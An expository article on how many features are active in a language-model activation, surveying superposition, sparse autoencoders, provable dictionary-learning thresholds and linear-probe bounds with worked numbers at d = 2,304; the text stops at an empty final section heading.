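# How Many Features Are Active in a Language-Model Activation?

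## What it means to count the active features in an activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for each one, a long vector of numbers that the model's layers update one after another. Many researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, suspect that this vector is a sum of simpler parts, the active features, each standing for one concept. They also suspect that each sum includes only a few of the many concepts the model can represent. How few is an open question. The activation contains only the total, so researchers can't count the parts directly.

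### Activations, features and superposition

Here an *activation* is the residual-stream vector at one token and one layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its number of dimensions, d, is in the hundreds for small models and can reach tens of thousands for large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the *residual stream* as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Anyone looking for concepts in the stream therefore has to look for directions.

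*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that a model's activation at the token "Canada" may be a sum of vectors for concepts like "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If so, the activation at "Chile" would include most of the same vectors, with "South America" in place of "North America". Each vector is some strength multiplied by a *feature*, which is a direction in activation space that the model is thought to use for one concept.

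The idea that concepts correspond to directions in this way is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made it popular. Part of the paper's case is that neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, but generally can't if it is stored in a more complicated way. The features themselves can still be complicated functions of the text. Working out that a token names a country, for example, may take many layers, and only the final step, from feature strengths to the vector, is linear.

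Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Language models arrange days of the week and months in circles, and numbers in a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version is much harder to refute, because a result for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models.

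How well a concept can be read linearly from activations also depends on how one defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes (linear maps used to read a property off the activations) were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones, but reached 99% when classifying stones as "mine" or "yours". Counting active features requires an assumption between the weak and the strong version, namely that directions account for most of the activation, even if a few concepts come in other shapes.

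A space of d dimensions fits only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model can presumably use more than a few thousand concepts. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Using such directions to store more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. It would help explain why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

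When two directions overlap a little, switching on one feature looks like switching on the other slightly. These small errors, called interference, can add up as more features become active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the readout for each feature is the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. The directions stay fixed, but the readout gets worse as more features become active. With one feature active, it is exact. With two active at equal strength, both come back at half strength. With all three equally active, the vectors cancel, and the activation is identical to one in which nothing is active.

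### The sparse model

In symbols, the picture so far is

x = Df + noise

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers. D is the *dictionary*, a matrix with d rows and m columns, where each column is the direction of one feature. The vector f has m entries, one strength per feature. Nearly all of them are zero, and k is the number of nonzero entries. For "Canada", f would have positive entries at "country" and "North America" and zeros at "verb" and "South America". The noise term is the part of the activation that Df doesn't capture. When m exceeds d, the dictionary is *overcomplete*, as in superposition.

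In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write the hypothesis in the same form but without the noise, and mostly consider vectors f with at most k nonzero entries. They justify this limit with the intuition that any piece of text expresses only a small fraction of the possible concepts. That seems right, but it doesn't include an estimate of that fraction.

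Researchers observe only x. They can collect billions of activations by running text through a model, but D, f, m, k and the noise are all part of the hypothesis.

The count k has a definite value only for a given dictionary and a given acceptable error. Any d linearly independent directions can reproduce any activation exactly, so a sum with k no larger than d always exists and is uninformative. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary can need only one active entry, because every possible activation can have its own direction. In the example, a single entry for "Canada" would replace the original four or more. Treating more of the activation as noise also lowers k.

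### Learning the dictionary

*Dictionary learning* is the task of finding D, and the f for each activation, from a large collection of x. Finding D would be an ordinary regression problem if we knew the strengths in each f. Finding the sparsest f that fits a known D is NP-hard in its exact form (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time), but it is often manageable when f is sparse enough and the directions overlap little. Since we start with neither, many classical algorithms alternate between estimating D and estimating each f.

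At best, we can recover D up to the order, sign and scale of its columns, which don't affect the count, and even that requires some assumptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the solution is in general not unique unless the dictionary meets a condition such as *incoherence*, which means that any two of its directions have a small inner product. According to the same paper, it is poorly understood whether dictionaries learned from language models meet such a condition.

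The usual tool for language models is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active hidden units. Bricken and colleagues chose it after trying several classical methods. They applied it to activations inside a one-layer model's MLP (the block of neurons in a transformer layer), not to the residual stream. They needed a method that scaled to the 8 billion data points they wanted to train on. They also worried that iterative solvers might be too strong and recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should separate features about as well as the model does. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later researchers who repeated it left open whether it holds empirically.

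An SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The *encoder*, on the first line, subtracts an offset b from the activation, multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias c and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The entries of the resulting vector z are the *latents*. The *decoder*, on the second line, adds up the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its latent, to give the reconstruction x̂. W_dec is meant to approximate D, and z to approximate f, but a latent may match a feature, a fragment of one, or a blend of several.

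The number of latents doesn't estimate m either, since whoever trains the SAE chooses that number beforehand. Shi and colleagues cite a caveat from the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

### How an SAE gets its L0

Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The SAE also has to keep z sparse, because a wide SAE could otherwise reconstruct the activation using a great many active latents. The *L0* of a vector is the number of its nonzero entries, and the L0 of an SAE is the average number of latents active per token. The common designs differ mainly in how they control L0.

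Bricken and colleagues use ReLU for σ, which sets negative values to zero, and add an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a coefficient λ times the sum of the latents' strengths. The trainer chooses λ, and L0 is a result of training. Because the penalty increases with how strongly each latent fires as well as with how many fire, the strengths come out too small.

JumpReLU SAEs, introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), avoid this by giving each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, however strong they are. Because this count changes in jumps, it gives no gradient for training the thresholds, so *Jumping Ahead* estimates one from the values close to each threshold. L0 still depends on λ, so reaching a target L0 means training several SAEs with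 different values of λ and keeping the one that comes closest.

Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at K. (The capital K distinguishes this setting from k in the sparse model.) Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the n × K largest latents across a batch of n tokens, so the average per token is K, though the number can vary between tokens. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

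Whichever design they use, trainers choose L0, either directly or indirectly through λ. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. The curve slopes downward because error generally falls as more latents are active, but the slope alone doesn't identify a correct L0.

### Several numbers under one name

"Sparsity" can refer to at least three different counts, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble.

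The *true L0* is the mean of k over tokens, i.e. the average number of features actually active per activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the term for synthetic data, where they control which features fire and so can count them. For a real language model, the true L0 exists only if the sparse model holds, and nobody observes it directly.

Researchers choose an SAE's L0, the number of latents active per activation, when they train it. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with K set to 16, 32 and 64 on the same GPT-2 Small activations, and Gao and colleagues used values from 32 to 512 on GPT-4. These numbers don't measure anything about GPT-2 or GPT-4, since a TopK SAE with K = 64 would have 64 active latents even on random vectors.

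A *recovery threshold* is the largest k at which a theorem guarantees that a given algorithm finds the dictionary. It depends on d, m, how much the directions overlap, and the algorithm. Up to logarithmic factors, it is near √d for some algorithms and close to d for others. These theorems are not about language models specifically. If k is above the threshold, the guarantee no longer applies, but the algorithm might still work.

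"Sparsity" can also mean how rarely a single feature is active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that each feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others. The average number of active features is then m(1 − S), which depends on m as well as S. If each of a million features is off on 99.9% of tokens, the average activation still has 1,000 active features, which is a lot for a model where d is a few thousand.

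The number of active features on a single token can differ from the average across tokens. The bounds of Garg and colleagues cover every f with at most k nonzero entries, so a token with many active features can exceed the limit even when the average is well below it. If features were independent, counts averaging 100 would have a standard deviation of only about 10. Features in language are surely not independent ("country" and "noun" tend to occur together), so the true spread could be much wider.

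SAEs provide weak evidence that k varies between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found that one of their BatchTopK SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The low counts included a cluster from the marker that opens each text, where the model has little to represent yet. A TopK SAE could not show this variation. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains that TopK assumes a fixed count for every token, while BatchTopK assumes that the counts are independent draws from one distribution. These are counts of latents, so they don't show how k itself varies, but it would be surprising if k were the same everywhere.

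The number of active features, k, matters for theory because every guarantee for dictionary learning requires k to be below some limit. If real activations exceed all of those limits, no existing proof guarantees that the dictionary can be found, however many activations we collect. An SAE will still return a dictionary, as it would for any data. In practice, k matters because researchers have to choose an SAE's L0 before training it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a wrong choice distorts the directions the SAE learns. They say that when L0 is too low, the SAE can reduce its error by blending correlated features, so a latent that looks like "country" may also contain some "noun".

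## How sparse the algorithms with proofs need the data to be

Theorists have been proving recovery thresholds for dictionary-learning algorithms since 2012. The early thresholds are near √d. Later ones are close to d but require stronger assumptions, much longer running times or far more samples. The examples below use d = 2,304, the width of the residual stream in Google's Gemma 2 2B, so √d is 48.

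### Where the square root comes from

If we could collect all the activations in which "country" is active, the direction they have in common would be easy to compute. Several early algorithms therefore begin by finding pairs of activations that share a feature, using only the inner product of the two activations. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) work out when the inner product reliably shows that two activations share a feature, in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*.

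Suppose that every feature direction has length 1, that each activation has k active features, and that each of these has strength +1 or −1 at random. The inner product of two activations is then

⟨x, x′⟩ = Σ_p Σ_q f_p f′_q ⟨D_p, D_q⟩

where p runs over the features active in x, and q over those active in x′. The sum has k² terms.

If the activations share no feature, every term pairs two different directions. In an incoherent dictionary, the inner product of two such directions is about 1/√d in size. The strengths are random, so about half of the terms are negative and most of the sum cancels. A sum of n terms with random signs typically grows like √n, so the k² terms add up to about k/√d in size.

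If the activations do share a feature, one term contains the inner product of a direction with itself. That inner product is 1, so the shared feature adds +1 or −1 to the total. The algorithm has to detect this signal of size 1 against noise of size k/√d.

For d = 2,304 and k = 10, the noise is about 0.2, and a shared feature usually stands out. At k = √d = 48, the noise is about 1, as large as the signal, and clustering by correlation fails for larger k. At k = 200, for example, the noise is about 4.2, so even a large inner product is little evidence of a shared feature.

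In practice, the method of Arora, Ge and Moitra becomes unreliable before k, the number of active features, reaches √d, which is 48 when d is 2,304. The method links two activations if their inner product exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. With a dictionary of 16,384 equally likely features and k = 10, only about 0.6% of pairs share a feature, but noise alone pushes about 1.6% of the remaining pairs over the cutoff, so most links are false. At k = 6, only about 3% of links are false. A higher cutoff would help at k = 10, but not at k = 48. Theorems usually avoid this problem by dividing the √d limit on k by a logarithm, which lowers it to about 6.

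This argument depends on the random signs. Without them, the k² terms could all have the same sign and add up to k²/√d, which reaches 1 at k = d^(1/4), or about 7. In SAEs the strengths are typically positive, so the assumption of random signs looks wrong for language models. *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) describes a standard fix, which is to subtract one activation from another and treat the difference as a single sample. The strengths in the difference are symmetric around zero, but it has about twice as many active features, so the noise doubles too.

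Activations can also share too many features. If features are active at random, two activations share k²/m of them on average. With m close to d, this average also passes 1 at k = √d. Beyond that point, almost every pair shares a feature, so a link carries little information. A very large dictionary avoids this problem (with a million features and k = 200, the average is 0.04), but the noise k/√d does not depend on m.

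### Guarantees up to the square root

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed was the first efficient dictionary-learning algorithm with a proof. It covers only noiseless data and *complete* dictionaries, in which m = d. The directions must be linearly independent but need not be incoherent. Each feature is active independently with probability k/d, and its strength is distributed symmetrically around zero.

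Their method puts all the activations side by side as the columns of a matrix, rather than comparing them in pairs. Each row of this matrix is a combination of hidden rows. There is one hidden row per feature, and it lists that feature's strength in every activation. Hidden rows are mostly zeros, and combining two of them produces a row with more nonzero entries, so the sparsest combinations of the visible rows should be the hidden rows. Finding the sparsest combination is too hard, so the algorithm minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the combination's entries, which is a linear program. A constraint built from one activation, or from the sum of two, rules out the all-zero answer.

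With the two-activation constraint, the algorithm recovers everything exactly for k up to a constant times √d. With one activation, the limit is a constant times √(d/log d). Both versions run in polynomial time and need on the order of d²(log d)² samples, which is about 320 million at d = 2,304 if the constant is 1.

Spielman and colleagues also prove that their approach fails when k is too large, and such proofs of failure are uncommon. Once k exceeds a constant times √(d log d), a mixture of all the features in the chosen activation has a smaller sum of absolute values than the correct row, so the linear program almost always returns the wrong answer. With a constant of 1, the failure begins at k = 134.

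Arora, Ge and Moitra extended the guarantees to overcomplete dictionaries, using the links described above. Ordinary clustering doesn't work because each activation belongs to k clusters, one for each active feature. Their algorithm takes two linked activations and, for each other activation, counts how many of the rest link to all three. This count is much higher if the three share a feature, so the algorithm can use it to collect all the activations that contain a given feature. It then works out the feature's sign in each one and averages the activations, so that the other features cancel and the feature's direction remains.

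Their main theorem has these conditions:

- The inner product of any two directions is at most μ/√d, and k is at most c · min(m^(2/5), √d/(μ log d)), where c is a small unstated constant.
- Active strengths average zero, have sizes between 1 and some constant, and are independent once we know which features are active.
- Any three features occur together at most a constant factor more often than they would by chance.
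- The number of samples N is of order (m²/k² + mk²) log m, plus a smaller term for accuracy, and the running time is about N²d.

For 16,384 features and k = 6, the formula gives nearly 80 million samples, far fewer than the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues wanted to use for their SAE. A stronger version of the co-occurrence condition can raise the exponent from 2/5 toward 1/2, but √d/log d is already the tighter limit at this size.

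The co-occurrence condition is harder to reconcile with language. Two features that are each active on one token in a thousand, and always together, co-occur a thousand times more often than they would by chance. Another theorem by Arora, Ge and Moitra allows stronger correlations, with co-occurrence factors that can grow slowly with d, but it lowers the limit on k to about d^(1/4).

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, independently developed a similar method. It needs fewer samples, with the number growing nearly linearly in m, but k can be at most of order d^(1/4) or m^(1/4), whichever is smaller. The limit is lower because the proof bounds the k² cross terms by their worst-case total, without using the fact that they partly cancel. The method recovers each direction up to a bounded error. For exact recovery,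 they assume that strengths are exactly +1 or −1 and that k is at most of order d^(1/5) or m^(1/6), whichever is smaller.

### Past the square root

The barrier at √d comes from these methods, not from a lack of information in the data. In the complete case, Spielman and colleagues prove that about d log d samples determine the dictionary uniquely even when k is a constant fraction of d. An exhaustive search could in principle find it, but would take too long to run at d = 2,304. So the question became how to get past √d in a reasonable time.

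*More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara et al., 2014) gives an algorithm that allows k up to d divided by a power of log d. It compares coordinates instead of activations. When a feature is active, the coordinates it strongly affects shift together. The shift is too small to see in one coordinate, but it shows up in the sum over a small group. The algorithm tries every group of a suitable size and expands the promising ones into full directions.

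Trying every group takes *quasipolynomial* time, meaning d raised to a power of log d, here of order (log d)². If the constant in that exponent were 1, this would take about 10^200 steps at d = 2,304. The theorem also assumes that each feature strongly affects a limited set of coordinates, and that the sets for different features overlap little. This may be reasonable for pixels in an image, but it doesn't suit the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning.

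Barak and colleagues assume neither incoherence nor special coordinates. If u is a feature direction, ⟨u, x⟩ is close to zero for most activations x and large for a few, so its high powers have an unusually large average. For some large even t, the average of ⟨u, x⟩^t over the data is a polynomial in u, and the directions that make it large are close to the features. Maximizing such a polynomial is hard in general, so they use the *sum-of-squares method*, which replaces the problem with a series of convex problems that approximate it more closely as they get larger.

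In their theorem, the algorithm runs in polynomial time when k/m is at most d^(−δ), for any fixed δ > 0, and in quasipolynomial time when k/m is a small constant. The theorem assumes that D doesn't stretch any vector too much, which in practice means that m is at most a constant multiple of d. The algorithm finds each direction only to within a fixed error.

The algorithm's running time is m raised to the power C · log m / log(m/k), where C is a constant. With m = 16,384 features and k = 100, the ratio of logarithms is about 1.9, so if C were 5, the algorithm would need about 10^40 steps. Barak and colleagues call their algorithm efficient only in an asymptotic sense and suggest that others could tailor it.

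They also point out that no algorithm can recover two features that are always active together with independent Gaussian strengths, because rotating the two directions within their shared plane gives exactly the same data. Their theorem therefore excludes perfectly correlated features, though it allows some dependence. Features that nearly always appear together seem plausible in language.

*Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) reduced the running time from quasipolynomial to polynomial when k/m is constant, but still only for constant error. According to *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022), sum-of-squares methods take longer than polynomial time if the error has to shrink even as slowly as 1/log d.

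Complete dictionaries, where m = d, are much easier to learn. *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning* (Schramm and Steurer, 2017) replaces the large convex programs with simpler matrix operations when the directions are orthogonal. Its method allows a constant k/m and features that are not independent. The running time is close to d⁵, or about 6 × 10^16 steps at d = 2,304, which is feasible. Novikov and White describe a method by Sun and coauthors that handles any invertible dictionary with k proportional to d, but its guarantee needs far more than d⁸ samples. Neither result covers superposition, where m exceeds d.

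### When features don't combine at random

Most of these proofs assume that the set of active features is random, or close to it. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) relaxes this assumption by letting an adversary choose the set in all but a small fraction of samples, where it is random. The features' strengths still have random signs.

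The algorithm generates many candidate directions from weighted averages of the samples, then takes each candidate's inner product with every sample and examines the histogram. For a true feature, the values cluster around zero where the feature is inactive and around its strengths where it is active. The noise is smaller than when comparing a pair of activations, because each inner product involves only the k features of one activation. The k cross terms add up to about √(k/d), instead of k/√d for a pair. At k = 200 and d = 2,304, that is 0.3 instead of 4.2. The test therefore works for k up to d divided by a power of log m, and the hard part is producing good candidates.

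For nearly arbitrary sets of features, the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time with k up to about √d. If all the sets are random, k can reach about d^(2/3). Both limits must be divided by a product of unstated powers of μ, log m, and σm/d, where σ is the most that D can stretch a vector. Because σ is at least √(m/d), this divisor grows quickly with the size of the dictionary. For 16,384 features, σm/d is at least 19. Dividing by even its first power would lower d^(2/3) from 174 to about 9, before dividing by any logarithms. The d^(2/3) result also requires the *restricted isometry property*, which means that D nearly preserves the length of every vector with at most k nonzero entries.

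Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also ask when polynomially many samples determine the dictionary, regardless of running time. It is enough for k to be at most d divided by a power of log m and for every three features to occur together in at least a small share of the samples. They give an example in which every pair of features occurs together but the data don't determine the dictionary.

Language probably violates the condition on triples. A token can't start with both "C" and "Z", so two features for these properties should never be active together. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee recovery of a dictionary with mutually exclusive features, which a language model almost certainly needs. Recovery may still be possible, since the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

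### SPORADIC

Novikov and White's SPORADIC (Spectral Oracle Dictionary Learning) was, to their knowledge, the first polynomial-time algorithm to handle overcomplete dictionaries and k close to d with an error that goes to zero as the number of samples grows. It goes back to using inner products between activations, but without deciding whether any particular pair shares a feature.

The algorithm starts with one activation, x_j, and computes a weighted covariance matrix of all the others:

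Σ_j = (1/N) Σ_i ⟨x_j, x_i⟩² x_i x_iᵀ

An ordinary covariance matrix describes how much the data vary in each direction. This one gives more weight to activations whose inner product with x_j is large. At d = 2,304 and k = 200, the squared inner product averages about 17.4 when two activations share no features and about 18.4 when they share one. This 6% difference is too small to show whether a single pair shares a feature. Averaged over enough activations, though, it slightly increases the weighted variance along the k directions that make up x_j.

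To isolate the stretch, SPORADIC subtracts the part of Σ_j that looks like the ordinary covariance, then takes the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These span nearly the same subspace as the features active in x_j, but they don't identify the individual features, because many different sets of directions span it.

To find individual feature directions, the algorithm repeats the procedure for many activations and intersects their subspaces. If two activations share exactly one feature, their subspaces meet in a line along that feature's direction. When k is large, two activations often share several features, so the algorithm intersects three or more subspaces. With 16,384 features and k = 200, two random activations share 2.4 features on average, and three share only 0.03. Most triples therefore share no features, but those that share exactly one reveal its direction. Novikov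 and White prove that a manageable number of intersections is enough to find every feature in the dictionary.

The resulting directions are rough. To improve them, SPORADIC projects each one onto the subspace of every activation to find which activations contain the feature. It then finds the direction in which those activations vary most. This new estimate is accurate enough to recover the sign of each strength, so the algorithm flips the signs where necessary and averages all the activations that contain the feature. The error of this average shrinks in proportion to √(m/N), up to a logarithmic factor.

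The guarantee holds for k up to d/(log d)^(6+η), for any η > 0, once d is large enough. It assumes that the set of active features is uniformly random, that their strengths are independent, symmetric and bounded, and that there is no noise. The dictionary must also be incoherent, have directions spread evenly through the space, and satisfy a version of the restricted isometry property. Random directions meet these conditions in high dimensions.

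The sixth power comes from combining two conditions in the proof. One error term is small only if m is larger than about d(log d)², and another only if k is below about d²/(m(log d)⁴). With the smallest allowed m, the second condition requires k to be below about d/(log d)⁶, and a larger dictionary lowers this limit.

Near that limit, SPORADIC needs about d⁴ samples, again ignoring logarithms. At d = 2,304 that is 28 trillion activations, several thousand times the 8 billion mentioned above. The running time is of order N²d², or about 4 × 10^33 steps. Novikov and White think a better way of removing the ordinary covariance could reduce the number of samples needed to d³, or 12 billion. For k near √d, their analysis already suggests that the number needed is closer to d.

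The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents a family of fast algorithms based on power iteration for dictionary learning and related models, though it calls these models somewhat idealized for most real data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers provable recovery by SAEs.

### The limits at a realistic size

The table evaluates each limit at d = 2,304, with natural logarithms and with every unstated constant, as well as μ, set to 1.

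| Result | Dictionary | Limit on k | Time | Value at d = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | complete, invertible | √d | polynomial | 48 |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | incoherent | √d/(μ log d) | polynomial | 6 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | incoherent | d^(1/4) | polynomial | 7 |
| Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues | features affect few coordinates | m/(log d)^2.5 | quasipolynomial | 14 if m = d |
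| Barak and colleagues | m at most a constant times d | m/d^δ | polynomial, exponent depends on δ | depends on δ |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, arbitrary sets | incoherent | √d, before divisor | polynomial | 48, before divisor |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, random sets | incoherent, restricted isometry | d^(2/3), before divisor | polynomial | 174, before divisor |
| Novikov and White | restricted isometry, m above d(log d)² | d/(log d)⁶ | polynomial | 0.01 |

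The last row gives a limit of a hundredth of one feature, because (ln 2,304)⁶ is about 215,000. That looks absurd for a limit that is supposed to be close to d. The formula still gives only 0.02 at d = 16,384, and it doesn't reach 1 until d is about 24 million. It overtakes √d only when d is around 10^20, so at any size that people build, the formula for the near-linear regime is stricter than the square-root threshold it was meant to improve on.

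The theorem is *asymptotic*, meaning it describes how the permitted k grows as d goes to infinity and leaves out constant factors, which could be large or small. It therefore doesn't show that SPORADIC fails on activations of 2,304 numbers. Using base 2 instead of natural logarithms, for example, divides the last value by nine, but the theorem is still the same.

Such a theorem establishes how fast the limit on k grows with d. If d quadruples, a limit near √d doubles, while one near d almost quadruples once d is large enough for the logarithms to matter little. The theorem also shows that an approach can work in principle, and under which assumptions. It doesn't give a number to compare with the k of a particular model, so even a k below the formula's value may be too large.

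Agarwal and colleagues give explicit constants for part of their theorem, so we can check whether it applies at a given d. Their error bound has to be below 1/4, and one of its terms is at least 32√(k/d). At d = 2,304 this term is 0.67 even for k = 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to any activation of that size, however sparse. For k = 10, d would have to exceed about 164,000. The conditions for exact recovery require d to be at least 1.5 billion for k = 1. These large numbers probably come more from a proof that wasn't designed to keep the constants small than from a weakness in the algorithm.

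Simulations suggest that the algorithms work in more cases than their theorems cover. Spielman and colleagues tested theirs on random complete dictionaries with d between 10 and 60 and k between 1 and 10, using only about 5d log d samples. The best version solved nearly every case except those with d = 10 and k of 6 or more. Even at d = 60, where √d is about 7.7, the largest k they tried was above √d.

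Novikov and White ran SPORADIC at d = 300 with 600 features and 10,000 to 22,000 samples, far fewer than d⁴, which is about 8 billion. The formula for k is also below 1 at that size, and 600 features are far fewer than the d(log d)² the proof requires, yet the algorithm recovered usable directions. In another experiment, starting at d = 500 and 30,000 samples, the largest k it could handle grew in proportion to d when the number of samples grew like d⁴, and more slowly with fewer samples. The results therefore matched the predicted growth rates but not the predicted sizes. All of these tests used synthetic data that fit the sparse model, with features combined mostly at random, so they are evidence that the theory's constants and logarithmic factors are loose, but they are not evidence about language.

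## How many active features a vector of given size can hold and reveal

The algorithms in the previous section must find the dictionary before they can identify the active features. A language model has an easier task, because its later layers have already learned the feature directions. So suppose we know the dictionary D and only need to recover f from x. If k is too large for this, the model can't read its own features either, so the largest k that allows recovery is an upper bound on the true L0, as long as the model needs to read features individually. The examples keep d = 2,304 and assume a dictionary of a million features.

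### When only one set of features fits

David Donoho and Michael Elad published a condition in 2003 that guarantees x has only one code with at most k nonzero entries. Suppose two different codes, f and f′, each have at most k nonzero entries and produce the same x. Then D(f − f′) = 0, so some group of at most 2k directions in D is linearly dependent. The *spark* of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent group, so two such codes can't exist if 2k is less than the spark.

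Computing the spark of a large dictionary is hopeless in general, so the usual form of the condition relies on the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two directions:

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This works because p directions are linearly independent if (p − 1)μ < 1. Each direction then overlaps too little with the others to be a weighted sum of them.

μ can't be very small when m exceeds d. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, quote the Welch–Rankin bound, μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is close to 1/√d for a large dictionary. Here it gives μ ≥ 0.021, so the condition never allows more than 24 active features. Among a million random directions, the closest pair has an inner product of about 0.15, which lowers the limit to 3. If the features for "North America" and "South America" had an inner product of 0.5, the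 limit would be 1, even for activations that contain neither feature.

This is mostly because coherence is a crude measure. Any 2,304 random directions are almost surely independent, so the spark is 2,305 and the sparsest code is unique up to k = 1,152. But finding that code could take an exhaustive search, and a little noise could change the answer. Novikov and White call √d a well-known recovery boundary even when the dictionary is known, presumably because of coherence arguments like this one.

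### Decoding with an algorithm

Compressed sensing, a field that grew quickly from around 2006 with work by Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others, gives a much stronger result. Garg and colleagues restate the classical theorem that some dictionary with d of order k log(m/k) allows exact recovery of every f with at most k nonzero entries. The decoder, *basis pursuit*, solves a linear program to find the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce x.

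A rough count explains the formula. There are about (m/k)^k possible sets of active features, so identifying one takes on the order of k log(m/k) bits. If each dimension carries a fixed number of bits, d has to grow in proportion to k log(m/k).

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, with random directions, nonnegative strengths and no noise, a typical f needs d of about 2k ln(m/k). At our sizes, that allows roughly 128 active features. But a neuron just takes one inner product with the activation, adds a bias and applies a simple function, rather than solving a linear program.

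### What linear probes can guarantee

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. *Linear representation* means that x = Df. *Linear accessibility* means that every feature i also has a probe, a vector b_i, that reads its strength from x to within ε:

|⟨b_i, x⟩ − f_i| < ε

They require this for all m features and for every f with at most k nonzero entries, each between −1 and 1. According to Garg and colleagues, the one-step readout that Elhage and colleagues described needs about k² dimensions, compared with about k for representation alone, up to logarithmic factors.

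The upper bound is that d of order k² log m is enough. The proof picks random directions and uses each one as its own probe. With d a little above 4(ln m)/μ², all inner products between different directions are probably below μ. A probe then returns the right strength plus at most k errors smaller than μ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps the total error below ε. For fixed k, m can grow exponentially with d, but the required d grows as k². With a million features, d = 2,304 and ε = 1/2, this proof guarantees this accuracy only up to k = 3.

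d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), whatever the directions and probes, provided ε isn't too small. If d is below this bound, some probe picks up interference of more than ε/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of those errors have the same sign, so activating only those k features shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

To show that such a probe exists when d is too small, Garg and colleagues put all the products ⟨b_i, D_j⟩ into an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries are close to 1 and its rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that such a matrix has a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is low, which means that two features interfere. The proof needs many interfering pairs, so they apply the theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and find a pair in each. A graph that links interfering features therefore has a link inside every group of that size.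 By Turán's theorem, such a graph has so many links that some probe must receive interference from at least 2k features.

Adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe barely helps. For k below √m, the same lower bound holds when features are simply on or off and the probe's reading only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. An increasing activation function never reverses the order of two readings, so if a probe with one can separate activations with and without a feature, a plain threshold can too. Vompa (2026) concludes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that standard SAEs, whose encoders work in a single step, are subject to the limits of linear decoding.

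Garg and colleagues also show that feature directions needn't be nearly orthogonal to each other. Suppose we add one long vector to every direction and a different long vector to every probe, with these two vectors nearly orthogonal to each other and to everything else. The directions become almost parallel, with coherence near 1, but the probes still work because each probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions. If all vectors must have length close to 1, this construction fails and the features have to be nearly orthogonal.

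### Noise for a typical set of features

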